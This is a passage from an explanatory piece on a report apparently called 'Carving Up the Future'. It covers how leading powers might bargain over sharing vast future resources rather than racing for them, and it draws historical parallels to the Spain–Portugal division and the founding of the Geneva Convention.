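In the same example, an equal division among all people would give the United States 420 of the 10,000 units and China 1,700, since they have about 4.2 and 17 per cent of the world's population. At even odds, both would accept this, because each would accept as little as 100 units. But the United States would prefer to race once it thought its chance of winning was above 66 per cent, because 10,000^0.66 is more than 420. It would accept an equal split with China until its chance reached 92 per cent. The opportunity for a deal that includes everyone else could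 therefore disappear long before the opportunity for a deal between the two leading countries.

The two leaders might also prefer to leave everyone else out from the start. If they split 10 billion galaxies evenly, there would be about 15 for each American, 3.5 for each Chinese citizen and none for the other four-fifths of humanity. Those people would need bargaining power of their own, such as control of the machines that make advanced chips, and would need to use it early.

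The disadvantage of agreeing early is that negotiators will know less. Spain and Portugal, for example, quickly agreed on a line dividing places they knew almost nothing about. Forethought still considers early sharing deals between major powers the most promising kind of early agreement, though also the hardest to achieve. It suggests that giving the deals an expiry date or limiting them to certain resources might make them easier to reach. Negotiators could also agree only on percentages and decide later which galaxies each party gets and what anyone may do with them.

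*Carving Up the Future* recommends drafting principles now, since leaders in a crisis will have little time and may borrow whatever text is available. The first Geneva Convention also began as a proposal. Henry Dunant, a Swiss businessman, saw the aftermath of the Battle of Solferino in 1859 and published a book proposing an agreement to protect people caring for the wounded. A committee of five took up the idea, and governments signed the convention in 1864.
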